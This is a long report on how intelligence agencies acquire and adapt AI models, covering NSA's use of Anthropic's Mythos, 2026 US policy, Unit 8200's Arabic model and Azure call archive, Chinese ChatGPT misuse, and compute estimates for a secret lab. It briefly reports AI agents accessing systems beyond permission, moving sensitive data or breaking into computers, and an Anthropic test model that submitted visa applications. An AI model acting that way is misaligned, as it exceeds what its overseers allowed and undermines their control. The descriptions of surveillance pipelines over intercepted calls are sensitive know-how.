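Parts of NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by 23 June, according to the headline of DiMolfetta (2026), *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. California Telegraph's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool* reports that NSA as a whole lost access after the export restrictions, while it was using the model to find software weaknesses. The California Telegraph piece is a repost of an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about a New York Times story, so DiMolfetta's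 narrower wording is safer.

A copy on an isolated government network would have kept working when Anthropic switched off its service, so the staff who lost access were probably using a version that the company hosted, unless they had to stop for legal reasons. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June and Anthropic restored the models, but it is unclear whether the NSA regained access.

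Officials told the New York Times in May that NSA and Anthropic were finalizing a classified contract. The contract left out language allowing "any lawful use" and barred the use of the model on Americans' data. The White House wanted it to be a template for other companies. The spy agencies could accept this ban fairly easily because the law already restricts how they collect information on Americans.

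Enforcing it would be harder, because an analyst may not know the nationality of someone on an intercepted call, and Anthropic can't see what analysts type. Its engineers at NSA might notice a breach, but secrecy rules could prevent them from telling anyone outside. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should set the limits on surveillance, rather than a few powerful people in a closed negotiation.

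The ban does not cover the civilian government. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes an October agreement that gives federal, state and local bodies a 40% discount on Claude, including for sensitive but unclassified work. In the Washington case, the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November to deny a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

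| Matter | Kind of evidence | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Designation upheld in Washington | Court ruling | In force; last known step is the government's opposition to a rehearing |
| Designation struck down in California | Court ruling | Permanently blocked |
| NSA's use of Mythos | Unnamed sources, several news organizations | Officially unconfirmed; access since June unclear |
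| Anthropic engineers at NSA | Financial Times report, relayed by The Decoder | Current presence unclear |
| $9 billion for chips | Unnamed officials | Approved by the White House in May; decision by Congress unclear |
| NSA contract excluding Americans' data | Unnamed officials | Close to completion in May; signature unconfirmed |

### Thirty days before anyone else

Two presidential documents from June set out how the agencies should get models in future. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, sets up testing before release for models with advanced hacking abilities.

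A developer can ask the government to assess a model still under development. Officials run classified tests on it, and the NSA's director consults other agencies before deciding whether it is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licence or permit for new models.

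The order also gives NSA a role in a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates patches. Early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws would help with repairs, but it would also help the agency's own hackers. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use during the 30 days but leaves the details to the agencies and companies. Those details would determine whether NSA may use a model it is testing to prepare its own operations.

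In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump told the agencies to acquire the most advanced models from several suppliers and to close the gap between what the public can use and what their own staff have. He also told them to plan secure computing sites and a test range for AI. Some of the rules are in a classified annex.

One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump did not name Anthropic, but the clause would address the Pentagon's main complaint about the company. If the reports about NSA are right, the Commerce Department triggered the kind of interruption he wanted to prevent within three weeks.

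As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. But an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report it to two White House advisers. An agency could therefore keep a supplier that the government otherwise avoids, as the NSA reportedly did.

### Access to "all the models"

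DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 27 August, in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, that NSA had taken a key role in the testing programme. Tim Kosiba, NSA's deputy director, would not say which companies were taking part, which models the agency relied on, or whether any developer had given it an unreleased model.

The testing programme had at least one exception to his "all": in August the White House told developers that it would leave out models with publicly available weights. This has little effect on NSA's use of those models, because it can download them once they are released. It may affect testing more, because a developer can hold back a dangerous model only before publication.

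The public figures don't include a separate cost for NSA's testing. The $9 billion request is partly relevant, since officials complained that the chip shortage was delaying tests, but the money would also pay for everyday use at several agencies. A rough calculation suggests the tests themselves would cost much less. Anthropic's long code-breaking projects cost about $100,000 each at its public prices. If NSA ran 100 tests of that size on each of 20 models a year, it would spend $200 million. Costs in the billions are more likely to come from building classified data centres and filling them with chips.

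NSA also seemed to be at an early stage in using the newest models for its largest job, sorting intercepts. David Imbordino, its cybersecurity chief, told the September conference that the agency was "looking at" how AI could sort far more of them, according to Defense One. He expected that analysts would soon use such tools to compare scattered pieces of information. Officials often describe secret work in the future tense, so his remarks are only weak evidence that NSA had not started.

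### A centre and a force

Two bodies have "super intelligence" in their names, but their known duties are much more modest than those of a government AI laboratory, which the names might suggest.

NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center is in the part of the agency that works with companies on cybersecurity. Trump's June memorandum still used the name "AI Security Center", and the new name appears to follow his order of 29 September to replace "AI" with "SI" in official language. The memorandum gave the centre a role in helping companies protect their models, which can include vetting employees, sharing threat intelligence, and stopping rivals from copying a model by training another one on its answers.

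NSA (2026) announced in October that the centre and other agencies had issued ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices cover AI agents that access systems they were not supposed to, move sensitive data or break into computers. NSA "strongly" encouraged organizations to follow them, which suggests that it cannot require them to.

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the group answers to Trump and Wiles and that it coordinates policy but does not regulate companies. Financial Express' *Who is Jay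 Clayton?* adds that it will not be an AI research laboratory.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes its first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated", but the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

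The Force can put pressure on companies in other ways. Michael is building a system for them to report breaches and hacks, and Ferguson's commission can investigate companies under its existing powers. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the Justice Department has a separate task force to coordinate prosecutions and civil cases and to serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group.

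On 3 December members of the Force met six companies that had signed a White House AI accord, which Trump calls "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year, and would aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January. Officials at the meeting also repeated their reassurance about the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies had found.

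Clayton's two jobs may conflict. As chair of the Force he helps decide what AI companies should tell the government, and as intelligence director he leads agencies that want those companies' best models. A company might hesitate to quarrel with him over an incident while negotiating a classified contract.

### Adapting a model to secret data

There is little public evidence about training on classified data. Trump's memorandum allows agencies to customize commercial models, or to develop their own when security or mission needs rule out a commercial product. He also told NSA and others to set up exchanges for sharing data and models between agencies across separate secure networks. These provisions show that adapting models is government policy, but they don't show how far any agency has gone.

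The Financial Times's report that Anthropic's engineers were at NSA to "adapt" Mythos comes closest to a specific case. "Adapt" could mean several things. The simplest is connecting the model to a secret database so that it can look up documents before it answers. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the model keeps nothing when the session ends. Staff could also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, which changes the weights. The fine-tuned model may then reproduce parts of those examples, so an agency would have to treat it as secret too and could not return it to the company.

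Fine-tuning a model on intercepts could take little computation. The million phone calls in the earlier example contain about 450 million words. Training a model of fixed size takes roughly the same amount of computation per word, so if a company originally trained the model on 10 trillion words, one pass through the calls would take about 1/22,000 as much computation as the original training. An agency could do this on the computers it already uses to run the model, and an outsider who measured their electricity consumption would see little unusual.

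Training a model on an agency's own material could also be worthwhile. In British tests in 2009, a commercial speech system became much more useful after training on calls like the ones it had to transcribe. Modern models start from a far higher level, but few have been trained on many conversations between smugglers in a rare dialect. An agency could also use its unpublished attacks to train a model on code-breaking problems. A program can check whether a key is correct, so a person wouldn't need to mark the model's answers.

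But this kind of training mostly improves performance on material similar to the examples. Training on a few hundred million words of phone calls would not make last year's model as capable as next year's. The agency would also have to repeat the training with each new model or fall behind the public versions.

### Building or buying

In the 1950s NSA could pay IBM to design a machine around its needs, but by 2026 it mostly bought products that companies had developed for general use. The models came from AI companies, the chips from Nvidia and the main classified cloud from Amazon. The White House was also telling agencies to adopt commercial models faster.

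This counts against the idea that NSA secretly had a much better general model of its own. An agency with such a model would hardly have needed the White House chief of staff to protect its access to a supplier the Pentagon had banned. It would also have had less reason to place that company's engineers inside its buildings, where they might learn secrets. The evidence rests on unnamed sources, and many of the officials involved might not know about a very secret programme. But several news organizations reported this behaviour, and it was awkward for the administration, which makes a cover story unlikely.

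An agency that buys a model can still work on it in secret. NSA could train a commercial model on intercepts and unpublished attacks until it was better than any public system at a few narrow tasks. The agency would still depend on the company for the next general model, but the company would not necessarily know what the agency had done with the last one.

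## What investigations show about AI surveillance in Israel, China and Britain

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Israeli army set up a team to look for military uses. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, wanted a commercial language model on its isolated internal network. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or let it install one there, so the unit set out to build its own.

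Outsiders know this largely because an intelligence officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, described the project at a conference in Tel Aviv in 2024. Three Israeli security sources later confirmed it to reporters from +972 Magazine, the Hebrew news site Local Call and the Guardian. The reporters published their findings in March 2025, including in +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. An officer promoting his project and anonymous sources talking to critical journalists have different reasons to mislead, so there is little doubt that the project existed, though some details rest on a single source.

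### A model trained on intercepted Arabic

Sayedoff said that existing models could handle only standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. Palestinians speak dialect on the phone, and few transcripts of such conversations are online. MI5 had the same difficulty in 2009 with Northern Irish accents. According to The Jerusalem Post, Unit 8200 also wanted its model to understand Lebanese dialects.

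A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. The text needs no labels and does not have to be interesting. One source gave the example of a caller telling someone to come outside because he is waiting by the school. The call has no intelligence value, but it is "gold" for training. This gives an agency a reason to keep calls it would otherwise delete.

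One source told the reporters that the unit had trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Other accounts mention "millions" of conversations, which would probably supply far fewer words. A three-minute call contains about 450 words, so it would take some 220 million such calls to reach 100 billion. Much of the text may have come from other sources, since Sayedoff said the aim was to collect all the Arabic data the state had ever held, and the 100 billion figure may also be imprecise.

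The unit had data that no company could get, but it needed people trained in industry to use it. It made little progress until the Gaza war began in October 2023, when the army called up reservists who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, a co-founder of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said that its employees' reserve duty was unconnected to the company, and Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

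The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it is unclear whether the army has used it since. It is also unclear whether the reservists built it from scratch or started from a model that anyone can download.

The army was already using smaller language models to sort intercepts, transcribe spoken Arabic, translate it into Hebrew and search it for keywords. Sources said the army used them to find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation, and to predict who might throw stones at soldiers during a raid. With the translations, commanders in the West Bank could choose people to arrest without knowing Arabic. One source said a commander might simply want 100 arrests a month.

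The army declined to answer specific questions. It said that professionals oversee its use of technology in a rigorous process meant to ensure accuracy.

### Asking an archive a question

The NSA's older speech software searched calls for a word the analyst had typed, so it worked only if the analyst guessed a word the speakers had used. A language model lets the analyst ask an ordinary question, such as "Who lent him money last winter?", and can find a relevant call even if nobody in it says "lend" or "money".

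In a common design, software transcribes every call, divides the text into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Passages about similar things have similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the closest lists and gives those passages to the language model, which writes an answer. Goshen said that an officer could ask such a system whether two people had ever met.

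The model can also summarise a person's life. Someone who makes ten three-minute calls a day produces about 1.6 million words a year, and an analyst working full-time would need nearly three weeks to read them. An agency can spare an analyst that long for a few important suspects. A model could summarise the same calls in minutes, so the agency could have a summary for anyone whose calls it stores.

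### Fluent mistakes

Britain's 2009 tests produced garbled transcripts, such as "the coma mission and mourn", that nobody would use as grounds for an arrest. Modern models are right far more often, but their mistakes are harder to notice because they are usually grammatical and plausible. A model may write a complete sentence where the recording contains only noise, or treat a joke about killing the other team on Friday as a plan.

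Searching adds other errors. An answer that two people never met means only that the software found no passage about a meeting. The model may also combine two cousins with the same name into one person, or attribute a son's calls to the father who pays for the phone. Its summary may present a guess based on one call as fact.

Such errors accumulate as the archive grows. Suppose that a model wrongly reads one innocent call in 1,000 as a threat, and that a person makes ten calls a day. The chance of at least one false threat is

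1 − 0.999^n

where n is the number of stored calls, assuming that the errors are independent.

| Calls stored for one person | n | Chance of at least one false threat |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 | 1% |
| One month | 300 | 26% |
| One year | 3,650 | 97% |

The rate is invented, but the pattern holds for any fixed rate. A model that is 99.9% accurate on single calls would flag nearly everyone at least once within a year. This problem adds to that of the low base rate, which undermined SKYNET's flags.

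A careful system would link every claim to the original recording so that somebody could check it, but a commander who doesn't know Arabic couldn't check a translation that way. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the reporters that people who use these tools often didn't build them and, according to research, tend to trust them more. The same reporters had earlier investigated Lavender, a program the army used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Sources told them the army knew that about 10% of Lavender's selections were wrong, and that human approval was a "rubber stamp".

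In the West Bank, mistakes may also be hard to discover. The army can hold Palestinians in administrative detention, a renewable six-month term without charge or trial, on evidence it does not disclose. A detainee who has not seen the transcript can't point out that it attributes someone else's words to him.

Israeli intelligence sources thought accuracy was not the most pressing problem. Several said a vague suspicion is often enough to justify detention. If so, even a model that made no mistakes would help the army find grounds to detain many people.

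### The calls on Microsoft's servers

A model that answers questions about millions of people needs an archive of their calls. Until about 2022, Unit 8200 stored calls from only the tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025 with the same two partners, reports that the unit then began storing the calls of millions on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

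Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021 and won his support for a separate area within Azure. Engineers from both organizations then worked together almost daily. Sources gave the goal as "a million calls an hour". They said Sariel went to Microsoft because the army's servers could not hold that much, although one thought buying more servers would have been considerably cheaper.

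The most widely repeated figure, 200 million hours of recordings, is an estimate that the Guardian made by converting a volume of data into hours of audio. The leaked documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data in the Netherlands by July 2025, but dozens of army units use Azure, and it is not possible to tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

A rough calculation suggests that recent phone calls accounted for only part of the data. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Cloud Used by Israel's Unit 8200 for Palestinian Surveillance* reports that the unit usually kept recordings for about a month. A million three-minute calls an hour would produce 36 million hours of audio in a month, or about 2,100 terabytes at the Guardian's conversion rate. Either the unit kept many calls for much longer, or most of the data was something else.

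Three Israeli intelligence sources said that the archive had helped the army plan air strikes in Gaza. Several said that it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. These claims depend on the sources, because the leaked documents concern Microsoft's dealings with the unit and not what the unit did with the recordings.

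Besides using Azure for storage, the Israeli army used it to transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, the Associated Press found in a separate investigation republished by Fortune. The army could then compare the results with those of its own targeting systems.

### What Microsoft looked at

In May 2025 Microsoft said its first review had found no evidence that the Israeli army had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research group, later argued in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that the review cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

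After the August article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. He mentioned the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, so it had disabled certain services for a unit of the ministry.

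To protect the ministry's privacy, the reviewers did not open its files and relied on Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages. They therefore confirmed that the ministry rented storage and AI services, but not that the files contained phone calls. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

After the August article appeared, the army denied that Microsoft was working with it, or ever had, on storing or processing data. Even this limited evidence is hard to reconcile with that denial. The denial might be true in a narrow sense, for example because the ministry was formally the customer, but Microsoft's records show that the ministry was paying for both kinds of service.

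Cutting off the service probably didn't end the surveillance. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* relays a claim that someone had hastily moved up to 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Dutch data centre. Moving that much over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about a week. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost Microsoft's AI analysis tools but the company remained a key supplier to the army.

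In May 2026 the head of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, Alon Haimovich, left after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that the company had also looked at other military units. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* adds that Israel had moved some of its defence systems to Amazon and Google. Ireland's data regulator has received a formal complaint, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager* (2026).

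In June Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The findings had not changed, and Microsoft was still selling the ministry cloud and AI services, including translation. It promised stricter checks before signing national security contracts and a review of how it handles employees' security clearances in some countries. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) points out that the company left out the managers' departures.

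The promise about clearances may matter most, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may learn what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. One intelligence source said Microsoft's local staff were not supposed to know exactly what the unit was storing, but that requests for more space for audio files made it fairly obvious.

### The army's own cloud

The army has since disclosed an AI system that runs on its own cloud. Al Jazeera's *أسرار "السحابة العسكرية" التي تقود عدوان إسرائيل على لبنان وإيران*, an Arabic article from April 2026 that draws on the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, describes an "operational information factory" that transcribes radio traffic, combines it with video and sensor data, and helps plan attacks in Lebanon and Iran. A foreign company could not cut off access to such a system by closing the army's account, but the army might still depend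 on foreign chips and software.

Less is known about how such systems choose individuals. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026) reports on Israel's killing in February 2026 of Ahmad Turmus, a 62-year-old liaison officer for Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group and political party. The newspaper attributes his selection to an algorithm that combined phone, camera and social media data. Israel acknowledged killing him, but the technical explanation comes largely from an unnamed AI specialist who described what the drones "probably" recorded and could have done. The account is plausible but does not establish how much software contributed to the decision.

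### Requests from China

Much of the recent evidence about China comes from customer accounts at OpenAI, an American company. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, but people there can reach it through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. The company's investigators look for abuse, ban the accounts responsible and publish some of the cases.

In October 2025 OpenAI described two such users. One wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. The probe would scan sites such as X, Facebook and TikTok for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other user, who was probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Firstpost's *Is China using ChatGPT for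 Uyghur surveillance?* (2025) explains that the tool would track travel by Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people.

Both users asked for sales or planning documents. A contractor can write a proposal for a product that does not exist, and OpenAI could not verify whether any government body had used the probe. The proposals are better evidence of what their writers thought officials would pay for than of what governments used.

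A similar request appeared in June 2026. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that a group running a campaign against US tariffs asked for the concept of an AI system that would monitor public opinion, automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and keep logs.

In one case that went well beyond a plan, a Chinese law enforcement official used ChatGPT as a kind of diary of a campaign against dissidents abroad. Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*, reports that the campaign appeared to involve hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. The official described faking a dissident's death with an obituary and pictures of a gravestone, and investigators found that false rumours of that death had circulated in 2023. This is strong evidence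 that the campaign was real, but weaker evidence about AI surveillance, because the official used ChatGPT mainly for record-keeping and other tools produced much of the campaign's content.

| Chinese case | Evidence | Stage it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Social media "probe" | Requests to ChatGPT | Plans and promotional material |
| Uyghur travel warning model | Request to ChatGPT | Proposal |
| Monitoring of "key persons" | Request to ChatGPT | Concept |
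| Database of 30 million faces in Heilongjiang | Police contract | Purchase |
| Campaign against dissidents | A participant's notes, partly matched with events online | Working operation |

The Heilongjiang contract, one of those in the economists' study of face-recognition companies, is better evidence than a proposal because a police department had agreed to pay. But the contract doesn't show that the system worked or that officers used it.

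OpenAI's cases are also a poor guide to the scale of Chinese surveillance. Its investigators can see only its own customers, and a careful official would use a Chinese model. The company also has an interest in contrasting itself with authoritarian governments. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* presents OpenAI's work against authoritarian abuse as part of a mission to build "democratic AI".

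ChatGPT's refusals may not have prevented much. In October 2025 the same law enforcement official asked it to plan an online campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. It refused, but hostile hashtags appeared later that month. The Week's *China could be co-opting ChatGPT to suppress dissidents* quotes an Axios report that the campaign went ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local computers.

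### Britain's silence

British agencies have had no comparable leak about language models, so the main account of their plans comes from GCHQ itself. Its 2021 paper gives examples such as mapping trafficking networks, finding signs of child grooming in chatrooms, detecting faked video and identifying malicious software. GCHQ chose to publish these examples, which few people would object to, and did so before ChatGPT was released.

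In March 2025, +972 Magazine reported in one sentence that British intelligence agencies were developing their own language models. It did not give its source or say what data the agencies used, who was building the models or how far the work had got. "Developing" could mean anything from training a new model to adapting one that a company had released. British law regulates the agencies' use of large personal datasets, and some of the training data could come from such datasets.

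Former British and American officials told the same reporters that Israel takes greater risks than their own countries do in using AI for intelligence analysis. They may well be right, but they were comparing their former employers with a foreign service, and outsiders know far more about the Israeli systems than the British ones.

### Who could have noticed

| Case | Who owns the computers | Who supplies the model | How outsiders found out |
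|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 8200's language model | Probably the army | The unit, with help from reservists | An officer's lecture and three security sources |
| Unit 8200's archive on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, for some AI services | Leaked company documents and 11 sources |
| Chinese users of ChatGPT | Mostly cloud companies, which rent them to OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI investigated the accounts |
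| British agencies' models | Not public | Not public | One sentence in a press investigation |

Microsoft and OpenAI both ran the services involved, but only OpenAI examined what its customers were doing. Microsoft treated the army's files as private and learned about the surveillance from a newspaper. So a commercial supplier is a useful source of evidence about surveillance only if its contract and its own policies allow it to examine how customers use its services.

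An agency that runs its own model on its own computers has no such witness. Unit 8200's project became public anyway, because it needed civilian experts who would return to their companies and because an officer wanted to talk about his work. A project with fewer outsiders and a more discreet manager might have stayed secret for much longer.

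## What budgets, buildings and chips show about a secret AI laboratory

Outsiders learned of Unit 8200's language model because people talked about it. A project whose staff kept quiet would still need money, electricity, buildings and chips, and outsiders can estimate how much of each.

A secret government AI laboratory is a state programme that trains or substantially develops advanced AI while its existence, scale or results are classified. It might train a frontier model from scratch or train a known model further. An agency could also use a model in secret, which would not really require a laboratory. These three cases differ greatly in cost and in how easy they are to detect.

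### What the budgets allow

The US government publishes only two totals for intelligence spending, one for the national programme, which funds NSA, the CIA and other agencies, and one for military intelligence. Congress gave the national programme $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The request for fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion, according to the same office's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026). The Department of War requests another $50.0 billion for military intelligence in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, which would bring the total to $131.9 billion if Congress approves both requests.

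The military programme received $18.6 billion in 2013 after cuts, according to ODNI, so the new request is about 2.7 times as large before adjusting for inflation. AI may explain some of the increase, but the breakdown is classified.

The best breakdown available is in the national programme's request for 2013, which Snowden leaked and the Washington Post published in part. Of the $52.6 billion requested, about $11 billion, or 21%, was for the Consolidated Cryptologic Program, which employed some 35,000 people at NSA and in the armed forces. This programme covers signals intelligence in general, not only code-breaking. About 4% of its budget, or $440 million, was for research and technology. If the cryptologic programme still received 21% of the national total, it would get about $17 billion in 2027.

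These totals could include a laboratory's budget without any outsider noticing. The government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, officially secret from 1961 to 1992. In the mid-1990s Congress discovered that the office had built up more than $1 billion in unspent money.

### Utah, Oak Ridge and Amazon's cloud

NSA's best-known computing site is its data centre in Utah, which opened around 2014. James Bamford, a journalist who has written several books about the agency, reported in WIRED in 2012 that the centre would have 100,000 square feet of computer halls and draw 65 megawatts. He expected NSA to use it mainly to store intercepts and break codes. Electrical faults destroyed equipment and delayed the opening by about a year, according to the Wall Street Journal.

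Bamford also described a secret NSA building at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the agency designed code-breaking computers next to one of the Energy Department's open laboratories. In 2009, Energy Department staff saw a plan for a much larger centre nearby, which would eventually draw about 200 megawatts. It is unclear whether NSA ever built it at that size, but the agency was evidently considering a site that large long before anybody needed one for language models.

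By 2026 the agencies were mostly renting their AI computing. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in computing for government customers and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top secret, secret and less restricted data centres. Construction was due to start in 2026, too late to do much to ease the chip shortage that officials described that May.

### Code-breaking machines and AI chips

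The agencies' long history of buying supercomputers is weaker evidence of AI development than it might seem, because a machine that is very good at code-breaking may be nearly useless for training a neural network.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation built an extreme example of special-purpose code-breaking hardware in 1998 to show how weak the government's 56-bit cipher was. The machine cost about $250,000 and had more than 1,800 custom chips, which together tried some 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours. Each chip could decrypt a block with one key, check whether the result looked like text, and move on to the next key, but it could not multiply decimals such as 0.3 and 0.7. The chips exchanged almost no data, so the machine needed no fast network between them.

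Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the results don't need to be very precise. The chips must fetch those numbers from memory very quickly and keep exchanging results so that every copy of the model stays the same. Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, has fast memory and special circuits for the multiplication.

AI chips can also be used for code-breaking. They have general-purpose circuits for the XORs and rotations that ciphers use, although a custom chip tries keys at much lower cost. Their multiplication circuits also help in attacks on lattice-based cryptography. In 2021 Léo Ducas and two colleagues used four Nvidia graphics processors to solve a lattice problem in 180 dimensions, a record at the time, in about 52 days. An agency that buys 10,000 AI chips may therefore want them for breaking ciphers, translating phone calls or training a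 model, and the purchase alone doesn't show which.

### The size of a training run

Developers measure training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in FLOP (floating-point operations). By public estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 took around 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, but it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable figure for useful work. If the run has to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, then

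chips needed = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 203 megawatts. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) similarly estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 150 megawatts in total, including about 70 for the chips themselves.

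The NSA's 65-megawatt Utah site could power about 46,000 of these chips, which would take 312 days to finish the same run. Commercial sites are already much larger. Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio uses 691 megawatts and has cost $18 billion so far, according to beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If all of that power went to these chips, they could finish the run in 29 days.

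At Meta's cost per megawatt, the 203-megawatt site would cost about $5.3 billion. The chips alone would cost $4.4 billion at an assumed $30,000 each, and it isn't clear how much of Meta's figure is for hardware, so a total of $5 billion to $10 billion is a fair guess. Spread over four years, that is $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion a year, which is 1% to 2% of the two intelligence programmes' combined budget but 7% to 15% of the estimated $17 billion for signals intelligence alone. Electricity for 100 days at $70 a megawatt-hour would cost only about $34 million.

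These figures depend on the assumptions. If the agency could wait 200 days, it would need half as many chips. Newer chips that do 10^15 useful operations a second at 2 kilowatts each would cut the requirement to 58,000 chips and 116 megawatts. But a laboratory also needs computing for experiments and failed attempts before a successful final run. If those took twice as much computing as the final run, the original 145,000 chips would be in use for 300 days.

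The US government could therefore afford one secret run of this size. Keeping up with the companies would be much harder, because the computing used to train the largest models has grown roughly fourfold a year in recent years. If that continued, a laboratory that matched the companies in its first year would need 16 times as much computing to match them again two years later, and better chips would offset only part of the increase.

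### Starting from somebody else's model

Further training of an existing model takes far less computing. The table uses the same chips and 100 days. The last row is for a single pass through the text of the million phone calls discussed earlier, which takes about 1/22,000 as much computing as the original training.

| Project | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 | 203 MW |
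| Further training at 10% of the original compute | 5 × 10^25 | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Further training at 1% | 5 × 10^24 | 1,450 | 2 MW |
| One pass through a million phone calls | 2.3 × 10^22 | 7 | 10 kW |

Seven chips could not hold a very large model, so an agency would use more and finish sooner. A thousand chips would take about 16 hours. Even the 1% project, which could include months of practice at code-breaking problems, would fit in a small part of the Utah site.

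An agency may not need the developer's permission either, since it can download an open model or steal a closed one. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) noted that China can't try Anthropic's Mythos and would have to steal it to learn what it can do. He listed model weights, training methods and chips among the things China may want to steal. A state that steals the weights skips the 200-megawatt stage, though it may not learn how to make the next model.

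### Would a state build its own?

GCHQ's early lead in public-key cryptography raises the possibility that an agency invented language models first and kept them secret. WIRED asked Gilbert Herrera, then NSA's research director, about this in a 2024 interview. Herrera said NSA could not have built the large models because it is not allowed to use Americans' data and because the models cost too much. He had heard that Microsoft was spending $10 billion a quarter on its computing platform. He thought only the largest cloud companies, and perhaps governments that ignore privacy, had enough money and data.

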